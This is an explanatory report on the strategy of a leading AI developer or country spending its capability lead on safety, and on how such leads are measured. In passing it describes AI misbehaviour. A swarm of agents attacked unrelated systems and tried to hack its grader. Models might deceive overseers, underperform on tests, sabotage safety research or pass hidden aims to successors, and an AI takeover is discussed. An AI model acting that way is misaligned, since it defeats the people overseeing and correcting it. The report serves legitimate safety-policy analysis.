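# Spending a capability lead on safety before deploying advanced AI

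## The idea of spending a lead on safety

Spending a lead on safety is a proposed strategy for developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The developer or country with the most capable systems uses its head start to test, align and secure them before going further, and accepts that rivals will narrow the gap in the meantime. The idea grew out of academic work in the 2010s on technology races. By 2025 the head of a leading AI company was publicly citing it as a reason for export controls on computer chips.

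The idea of spending a lead on safety comes from a worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Aligning a system means preventing this. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but a misaligned system that plans better than its supervisors could do much more harm, up to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. Methods for aligning systems, and for checking whether the alignment has worked, are imperfect. Improving them takes researchers, computing power and time, and time is the scarcest of these for a company in a race.

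### The argument

A developer with no rivals could test a new system for as long as it liked, though it would lose some income and its customers would miss some benefit during the delay. A developer with rivals also risks letting them catch up while it tests. In this report, the leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one closest behind it. The capability lead is how far the leader's best AI is ahead of the follower's, usually stated in months.

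The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very advanced system whose controls need six months of work after the rest of the system is ready, because engineers can only build and test them on the real system. If the follower is two months behind, a leader that does this work loses first place after two months, and for the remaining four it can only hope that the new front-runner takes the same precautions. If the follower is ten months behind, the leader can finish the work and still be four months ahead.

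A developer spends a lead (some writers say "burns" it) when it slows capability work, or moves resources to safety, while followers close the gap. The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of the easiest one. The size of the lead limits how much of this tax the developer can take on and still be first. Beyond that limit, it has to choose between more safety and staying first.

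A lead measured in months can overstate how long the leader could stop before being caught. A follower may be a year behind but need only six months to reach the leader's present level, because it can copy what the leader had to discover. Catch-up time, which is how long followers would need to reach that level if the leader stopped now, is therefore the more relevant measure for a leader considering stopping.

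The leader can also use its lead by slowing down rather than stopping. Suppose that the leader and follower normally advance at the same rate, that the follower is six months behind, and that the leader shifts enough effort to safety to halve its progress. The follower then needs twelve months to catch up. Over that time the leader gives up six months' worth of progress, the same as if it had stopped for six months, but the safety work has twelve months to run, which helps when that work can't be hurried. Deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without a full halt, is called pacing. One developer can do it alone, or several can agree on it.

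Safety measures may also make an AI perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a close rival could hardly accept that, but one with a large enough lead could use the slower AI until somebody found a safe design without the handicap.

The case for guarding a lead rests largely on the premise that being overtaken is bad for safety, which is true if the follower is less careful than the leader. Bostrom expected trouble because the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If the nearest follower were as careful as the leader, being overtaken would do far less harm, and the case would be weaker.

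The argument also assumes that making a system safe requires giving up something, but not everything. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, so a lead is unnecessary. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so no lead is long enough. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, commenting in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suspected that safety and capability might even support each other in AI that works closely with people over long periods. That seems right for much product work, because a system that does what its user meant is a better product. It is less reassuring for safety work whose benefit no customer sees, such as checking whether a model would deceive its overseers if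 it had the chance.

### What a leader can delay

"Slowing down" covers three separate decisions, with different costs.

A developer can delay training a stronger model. This uses up its lead faster than any other option, because its capabilities stop advancing while followers catch up at full speed. It is also the only option under which the dangerous system does not exist and so cannot be stolen.

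Alternatively, the developer can train the model and let safety researchers study it, but not put it to work inside the company. The developer then loses whatever help the model would have given its engineers. That loss could be very large under automated AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, because the company would be doing that research without its most capable model. The reason for holding back is also strongest then, because a misaligned model that helps design its successors might pass its aims on to them.

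A company that delays only the release to customers gives up revenue and the lessons of wide use, but its capability lead need not shrink. The lead may grow, because the company's engineers keep working with the stronger model while competitors can't train their own models on its outputs (distillation). The delay protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about a misaligned system already in use inside the company. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is being cautious or keeping an advantage to itself.

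Bostrom's later work focuses on the period between building a system and deploying it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his argument that safety research should progress fastest just after developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), when they finally have a real system to study, and that returns then fall quickly. For many scenarios, he therefore favours reaching AGI fast and then pausing, perhaps for weeks or months, before deployment. A leading developer that followed this advice would save its lead for the period after training.

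### How the idea developed

Part of the idea first appeared in a mathematical model of an AI race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams could give up some safety for a better chance of winning. When all the teams knew one another's capabilities, the top team's safety depended on its lead over the second team. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described the same dynamic in words.

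The six-month example comes from a paper in which Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their work. The paper was already part of the debate on openness when Krakovna (2016) surveyed that debate in *Clopen AI* in August. One of Bostrom's arguments against openness was that it makes competition closer, so that no developer can pause without giving up the lead. But he also noted that close competition makes a single developer less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

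In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project would need at least 50 percent more time than one cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power. His evidence was that engineering projects such as space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems take much more work than versions whose failure would not matter. These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but they do not show how long it would be for a technology that nobody had built.

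Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares listed ways a team might use up its lead in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which he wrote in July 2017 and published later. He imagined a company that could have its system improving itself within a year if it were reckless, and asked what might make it stop and rebuild. The engineers might want alarms for certain kinds of reasoning but find the system's reasoning too opaque to classify. They might discover that the system is pursuing the wrong objective and have no way to give it another. A repair to one part of the system might break a distant part. Soares thought these examples were too optimistic. He expected a team to see signs of hostile intent in its system and have no idea how to remove it, and extra months are of little use in that position.

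The name "alignment tax" dates from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes his definition, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The talk appeared in writing the next April as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*. He distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* lists persuading developers to pay the tax and helping them to coordinate as examples of the first, and making algorithms easier to align as an example of the second. A lead lets one developer pay the tax without waiting for everybody else to agree, and research that reduces the tax shortens the lead needed to pay it.

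In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of work that could reduce the risk from misaligned AI. He argued that a company several months ahead could use its first roughly human-level systems to do huge amounts of alignment research and, if that research failed, to produce convincing demonstrations of danger. This makes a month of lead late in the race worth far more than a month today, provided the systems doing the research are themselves trustworthy. He also said that helping AI companies had the worst downside of the four, because a company can nearly always argue that it must hurry now to be careful later. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

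Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, extended the idea from companies to countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" over China so that they can "cash in" parts of it for safety. With a two-month lead, he wrote, they would have no margin and would race, but with two years they could delay for, say, six months at the critical stage or give a large fraction of their computing power to alignment. This argument is somewhat at odds with his view that a lead of mere months might be militarily decisive, because a government that believes this will be reluctant to give up even one month.

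In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that chip export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, a "security buffer". He argued that they could spend part of it on making interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, a dependable check for dangerous flaws before going on to truly powerful AI.

By his own forecasts, a two-year lead might not be long enough. He would bet on interpretability reaching that standard within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even using all of a two-year lead would only extend the later of those dates to 2029. The lead would be long enough if powerful AI arrives later than that, or if research moves faster than he forecasts. Anthropic was aiming for faster research, with a goal that interpretability would reliably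 detect most model problems by 2027.

### Four conditions

In a comment published with the list, Soares says a developer would need three things: a strong concern for safety, resources that give it hope of more than a year's lead, and enough secrecy to avoid losing that lead at once. The extra time must also be useful, and the strategy fails if any of these four conditions is not met.

A lead can be spent on safety only if it is a lead in finished models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits democracies with a substantial lead in computing power, for example, but that is not yet a lead in the models built with it. The lead also has to belong to whoever means to spend it. A company that is a year ahead of every foreign rival but a few weeks ahead of a domestic one can decide on its own to spend only those few weeks.

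A lead has to last until the leader's systems become dangerous. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's capabilities to others through copying, theft, publication, hiring or independent discovery, reduces the lead whether or not the leader is spending it. The leader can observe only its current lead, and a comfortable margin now is weak evidence that it will still have one when it needs it.

A lead improves safety only if developers can use the extra time well. Some safety work goes faster with more people or computing power, and some has to wait for a system that does not exist yet. Many plans lead up to a handoff, the point at which people entrust further safety research to AI systems. Under such a plan, developers have to use the months before the handoff to establish that those particular systems can be trusted with the research, which is a narrower task than solving alignment for good.

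The leading company also has to choose to spend its lead on safety. A lead gives it room to slow down but no motive to do so, and the income from a stronger model is a motive not to. Amodei hoped for a national buffer, but he doubted in a footnote that companies within democracies would slow down to address risk, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. If so, some of the evidence for spending a lead on safety may appear only after a company has begun to do it.

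## How a capability lead is defined and measured

A leader considering slowing down needs to know how far ahead it is, and published estimates vary widely. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated how far China was behind the United States. The gap was about six weeks on one popular index and about five months on another. A third estimate, eleven months, was how long Chinese developers would take to match the best American model of that spring.

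These numbers differ partly because they measure different gaps. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach a level the leader has already reached). Most published figures are backward-looking, because they need only past data. The forward-looking gap is closer to the catch-up time but can be shorter. This is because scaling01's projection extends a trend during which Chinese developers could learn from new American models, and a pause would end that help.

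### Release dates at equal scores

The simplest way to measure a lead is to count the months between the release of the leader's first model to reach a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and the release of the follower's best model, which got the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method to compare open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from a set of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap is little help in estimating how long open-weight models would take to gain the other nine points.

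This measure is popular because release dates are public and the result comes out in months. It is also sensitive to details of the method, because scores rise in steps. To compare China with the United States, the research group Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day when the best American model was no better. yaroslavvb finds the first day when a closed model reached the score. The two methods disagree whenever the top score stays the same for a while. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored about 150 on Epoch's index. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 had the same score in August 2025, but no American model was clearly better until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind by yaroslavvb's method and less than five by Epoch AI's.

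### Merged indexes

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. In the standard form of the method, the predicted score is

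score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how sharply it separates models of similar capability. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results, so a model need not have taken every test. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

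People choose the weights in the Artificial Analysis index, and when scaling01 examined it, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the total. Kimi K3 was good at both and was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, partly because it did worse in mathematics than an American model released seven months earlier. scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability, which seems right, but a developer worried mainly about AI agents that write software might learn more from the index weighted towards them.

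Some reports state the gap between the US and China as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October. These figures are of little use for planning a pause, because a 3 percent gap might take weeks to close on an easy benchmark and a year on a hard one.

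### Turning points into months

Index points can be converted into months by assuming a rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The difference was worth

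5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at the usual rate. Yet by 17 November Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The four-month lead had lasted about a week.

The calculation gives the time the frontier normally takes to advance five points, not the time OpenAI needed to catch up. OpenAI must have had its next model nearly ready on 9 November, so it was not starting from GPT-6 Astra. Release dates would have been a better guide here. Anthropic's previous public model had scored below GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic first passed 169 on 9 November, and by release date OpenAI was only days behind.

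Converting points to months also depends on the assumed rate of progress. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, which would make five points worth 2.4 months. The scores are uncertain too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model 166 points, three fewer than the November figure. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new test results can change an old model's score, in this case by more than two months' worth of progress. In May, Epoch gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158 with a confidence interval from 155 to 166, which is about nine months wide at the usual rate. Most recent models had similarly lopsided intervals, so they probably share much of the error, which affects the differences between their scores less. Even so, a five-point difference is a weak basis for deciding to stop.

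Epoch's figures for open-weight models show the same discrepancy. Between January and May 2026, these models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points. That gap was nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress, but only four months by release dates. Epoch compared the eight points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

### Computing power

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), so a lead in compute suggests a future lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. It also cited projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its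 usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed the export of advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls, cited an analysis that put Huawei's 2026 output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in total processing performance.

By these numbers, Chinese models should be at least a year behind, but most estimates from 2026 put them closer. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies evading export controls and distilling American models. A tenfold compute advantage may also be worth less than one to two years. Either way, compute is a better guide to how a lead will change than to its current size.

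Total compute also leaves out how the chips are used. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed that American companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A company that did this would be spending its lead quickly, but its total compute would not reflect that.

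### The ability to automate AI research

A general index may miss the capability that matters most for safety. If one company's models are much better at AI research, they can help build the next generation sooner, and a small lead can grow. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that regulators use an index like the ECI, perhaps focused on risky capabilities such as automated AI research. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. Measuring a lead in time to such a milestone would directly inform the decision to slow down.

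Existing tests cover only parts of this ability. The benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 fields, including AI self-improvement. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was months behind overall but level with Fable 5 at optimising GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. So a follower can be at the frontier in one part of AI research while trailing in others.

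scaling01 also puts the doubling time for the length of software task that models can complete at about four months, where length means how long the task takes a person and the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, a lead of four to eight months means that the leader's models can handle tasks two to four times as long. Whether that matters depends on how close either side is to automating whole research projects.

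High scores may also overstate how much of the work a model can take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

If regulators tied restrictions to tests of research ability, companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks, and by having AI auditors check whether the company had trained its models to hide their ability.

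### Why public scores mislead

Outsiders often cannot test a company's best model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, but only selected partners could use it. Anthropic later described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate the related Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

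The safety measures on a public model can also lower its scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system sent about 8 percent of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers had to decide whether they were measuring the product customers get or the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mostly reports scores with safeguards on, which is reasonable for customers but may understate the capabilities the company has internally.

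In July scaling01 argued that unreleased models made the American lead look smaller than it was. The analyst presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training, and thought that longer safety testing by American companies could add another month to the gap. This is plausible, but Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and Anthropic's *2028* says they seem to be moving towards keeping their best ones proprietary. Between two American companies, there is less reason to expect unreleased models to make the lead look consistently too small or too large. Each company knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at the other's, so each may easily think it is further ahead than it is.

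Developers can also choose benchmarks that favor their models or train for the most widely watched ones. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber or biological capabilities, long documents or serious mathematics.

Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October 2026, adding harder tasks and more private tests. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. 祁 thinks the old tests may have hidden this gap. Private tests are harder to train for, which supports that reading, but the new index also measures a different mix of skills.

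The size of a lead depends on the skill being measured, and sometimes so does which model is ahead. Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering. The gap can vary even within one field. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as an American model from four months earlier, but in longer simulated attacks it matched one from seven months earlier. Longer tasks are closer to what a real attacker would have to do, so a developer worried about cyberattacks should probably give more weight to the seven-month figure.

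### Companies and countries

A country's lead is usually the gap between its best model and the other country's best model, regardless of which companies built them. In November 2026 the United States was months ahead of China, but its two leading companies were roughly tied, so neither company alone had months to spend on safety.

The follower's side has a similar complication because the top-scoring Chinese developer changes often. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. In Epoch's data, the highest Chinese score on the ECI between December 2025 and April 2026 belonged in turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot again, though often by margins well within the error. An American company that studied only one of them could have misjudged how close China was. For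 the same reason, a promise of restraint from one Chinese company would not stop China from catching up.

A country can also lead while some of its companies trail foreign rivals. In July, scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index put Google behind the leading Chinese developers. By December, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 points on the revised index, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that seems to have dropped out of the race can catch up within months, so a leader planning a pause has to watch more than its nearest rival.

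### The latest measured gaps

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the raw American lead over China was four to eight months. The group added that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distillation and from American algorithms. It presents the four-to-eight-month range as a judgement and shows no calculation, but the range agrees with scaling01's ECI figures and with Epoch's long-run average of seven months.

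| Comparison | Measure | Gap | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | ECI | Rough tie | November 2026 |
| OpenAI and Google behind Anthropic | Artificial Analysis, from 祁 | 3 points | December 2026 |
| China behind the US | Judgement of the AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | August 2026 |
| China behind the US | ECI trend lines, from scaling01 | 6.1 months | July 2026 |
| China behind the US | Artificial Analysis trend lines, from scaling01 | 2.9 months | July 2026 |
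| China behind the US | ECI, from Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI, from Epoch AI | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber tests, from AISI | 4–7 months | Model of June 2026 |

Newer figures for open-weight models come from narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October). Both are larger than the four months on the general index, but they don't show that the overall gap has widened, because they cover different skills. Nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight in the period Epoch studied, so its comparisons for Chinese models and for open-weight models overlap and are not independent evidence.

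It is unclear whether the American lead over China grew in late 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and the revised Artificial Analysis index also suggests a larger lead. Weeks earlier, China Daily had reported a record-low gap. New American models, new tests and different indexes all contributed to the difference between these reports. The four-to-eight-month range still looks like a reasonable central estimate, though the top of the range is more plausible than it was in the summer.

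### What a lead should be a lead in

In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) objects that people who talk about a "lead in AI" seldom say what they mean. He was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he points out that a country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or consumer adoption, among other things, and that different countries may hold these leads. He asks whether an advantage works outside the tests, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it can be deployed at scale and will survive the next model release.

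The objection is a strong reason not to treat a leaderboard as a measure of national power. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point by separating compute, models and applications, and it expects China to do best in applications. Anthropic's *2028* likewise counts adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts, though it considers model intelligence the most important.

For decisions about safety, much of Bauschard's list matters less. A rival that is ahead in factory robots is not necessarily close to building a system it can't control. His demand for specifics still applies, and a definition fit for such decisions would have to include at least the following:

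- Whose lead it is, and over whom. A company acting alone should count every developer that has not agreed to slow down, including those in its own country.
- The dangerous capability in question, such as automating AI research or carrying out cyberattacks, with a threshold that testers can check.
- The models compared. These should include unreleased ones, tested with safeguards off.
- The catch-up time if the leader stopped, as well as the backward-looking gap.
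- A cautious lower estimate. A company that plans a six-month pause around an average estimate of six months has roughly an even chance of losing its lead before it finishes.

A company could then claim, for example, "If we stopped training today, there is a 90 percent chance that no other developer would have a system able to automate AI research within five months." A policy that refers only to a "significant lead" does not specify the capability, the length of time or the probability. To support such a claim, a company would need information about its rivals' unreleased models, which they have little reason to share. Public scores and tests of its own models would not be enough. The AI Futures Project's proposal to give auditors access to every American company's internal models would supply part of that information, but it would not cover models in China.

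## What lead time can buy and when to spend it

Different kinds of safety work may most need time, computing power or skilled people. They also differ in whether extra time is more useful early or late.

### What each kind of work needs

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Safety work | Calendar time | Computing power | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer testing | Medium | High | Medium |
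| Interpretability | High | Medium | High |
| Retraining after a fault | High | High | Medium |
| Better security | High | Low | High |
| Outside review | Medium | Low | High |
| AI systems doing safety research | Low to medium | High | Medium |

A company with more chips can finish a fixed set of tests sooner, because most tests can run side by side. Repairs are slower because engineers have to find a fault, fix it and test again, and each round can start only when the previous one ends. People also have to think of the right tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Testers who checked only whether the agents finished the task could have missed this behavior.

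Progress in interpretability depends on new ideas, which a company can't schedule for a seven-month pause. Amodei forecast in 2025 that the field would need five to ten years to produce a dependable check. A short lead is more useful for taking methods that already work and applying them to a new model.

Retraining uses a lot of computing power and also takes time, because the new model needs the same tests as the old one. It may not work the first time. If researchers catch a model deceiving them and train it to stop, they may only teach it to avoid getting caught, and they may reveal how they caught it. It could be safer to find the cause and go back to an earlier stage of training, but that would use up more of the lead.

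Security work needs specialists and time to change how a company runs, but it is also the use of lead time most likely to recover some of the lead. According to the AI Futures Project, American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state. If they race to superhuman AI without better security, China could have the same capabilities almost immediately. The group thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI.

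Amodei wants every leading company to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, so a company that recruits them only when a pause begins will lose part of the pause.

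AI systems that do safety research turn computing power into labour. An alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, includes an estimate of how much they would help. If AI systems multiply the speed of labour in AI research by r, one version of the estimate puts the speed-up in safety research at

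s = r^0.6

When r is 3, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, rising to about 5.1 times as fast when r is 15. The roadmap's estimate for the average speed-up between those two points is about 3. Safety research gains less because its results are often hard to check, and AI systems tend to be worse at such work.

On these numbers, AI help alone would speed up capability research fifteenfold and safety research only fivefold, so safety would fall behind. That is a reason for the company to pause capability research once the help is substantial and use it for safety work. People would still have to check the results, because a misaligned system might sabotage the research, and even an aligned one might produce arguments that sound right but are wrong.

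### Early or late

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues that more time before risky AI arrives makes the alignment tax easier to bear. He adds that, for a given total amount of time, it is better to have more of it near the end, when models are close to being dangerous. Researchers then have a better idea of what risky systems will look like, can run experiments on similar systems, and can align the specific models that matter.

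He adds that the effect of a lead depends on where it came from. If the lead grew because rivals slowed down, the leader still has as much time before dangerous AI arrives. If it grew because the leader sped up, dangerous AI arrives sooner, and rivals may speed up in response. A company that races to build a lead for later gives up time early on to gain time later, and it is uncertain how much it gains for each month it loses.

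Amodei uses a similar argument to explain why he now supports slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He was also reacting to the swarm incident and to much faster progress since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI helping to build AI.

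His argument is convincing for experiments on dangerous behaviour, which need models capable of it. It is weaker for tools and institutions. Interpretability research is slow, so extra time in 2023 would have helped, no matter how weak the models were. The same is true of security and of training outside evaluators.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted developers to slow down at the "most treacherous stretch" of the journey. The AI Futures Project had also argued for slowing down late. In August it pointed out that if companies hold capability research to a constant share of their computing power, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The group would prefer most of it to come later, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and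 governance. It was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but its members disagreed about whether to begin at once.

One argument for slowing down early is that a government that plans to do so later may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the milestone for slowing down after AI has passed more dangerous ones. An early slowdown also sets a precedent and gives officials and companies practice. The main drawback is that the leader may have less of its lead left for the late stage, though this depends on how much rivals would have stolen from the leader if it had moved faster.

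Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues for early work, because events may move much faster than human institutions when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. That would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Although a company can rent more chips during a crisis, a government can't set up a competent regulator in a few weeks.

One compromise is to prepare early and slow down only when a specified danger appears. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed one, policy would encourage companies to move resources from those activities to safety research, or to spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids slowing down needlessly, but companies and officials must be able to recognise in time that a threshold has been crossed.

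By December the AI Futures Project was recommending an immediate halt. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then favors trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He doesn't think an extra year or two would be enough to work out, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, the best use of a short lead may be diplomacy, which doesn't have to wait for more capable models.

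The time a company gains also depends on which activity it delays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on Anthropic's delay on 30 November. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first large stage of training, with other research continuing. In the model's median case, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The small effect makes sense because researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks and use the improvements in the delayed run.

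Anthropic has also committed to an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI R&D. The forecasting model predicts that if developers did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. These medians come from wide distributions, but they suggest that a short wait after every model slows progress more than a longer delay to a single training run.

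### Plan C step by step

The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap gives the most detailed account of how one company might spend its lead. It calls this situation Plan C, a term from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Greenblatt's scheme, Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, and Plan B relies on time secured by the US government. Under Plan C, the leading company can use its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a company has so little interest in misalignment that a small internal team must work on it with limited computing power.

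The roadmap, which describes itself as rough notes, assumes a lead of one to twelve months and managers who lean towards carrying on but would accept a costly slowdown of several months. It says that with so little time, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows the plan.

The plan begins with a preparation period, which is already under way. It lasts until AI systems at least triple the speed of labour in AI research, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. The plan is based on the view that, until then, models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

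In the next period the company keeps making its models more capable and has them work on safety. It can no longer assume the models are trustworthy, so it limits what they can do and monitors them. The main worry in the paper is that a misaligned model would secretly give its successors its own aims, and the second is that it would sabotage the safety research.

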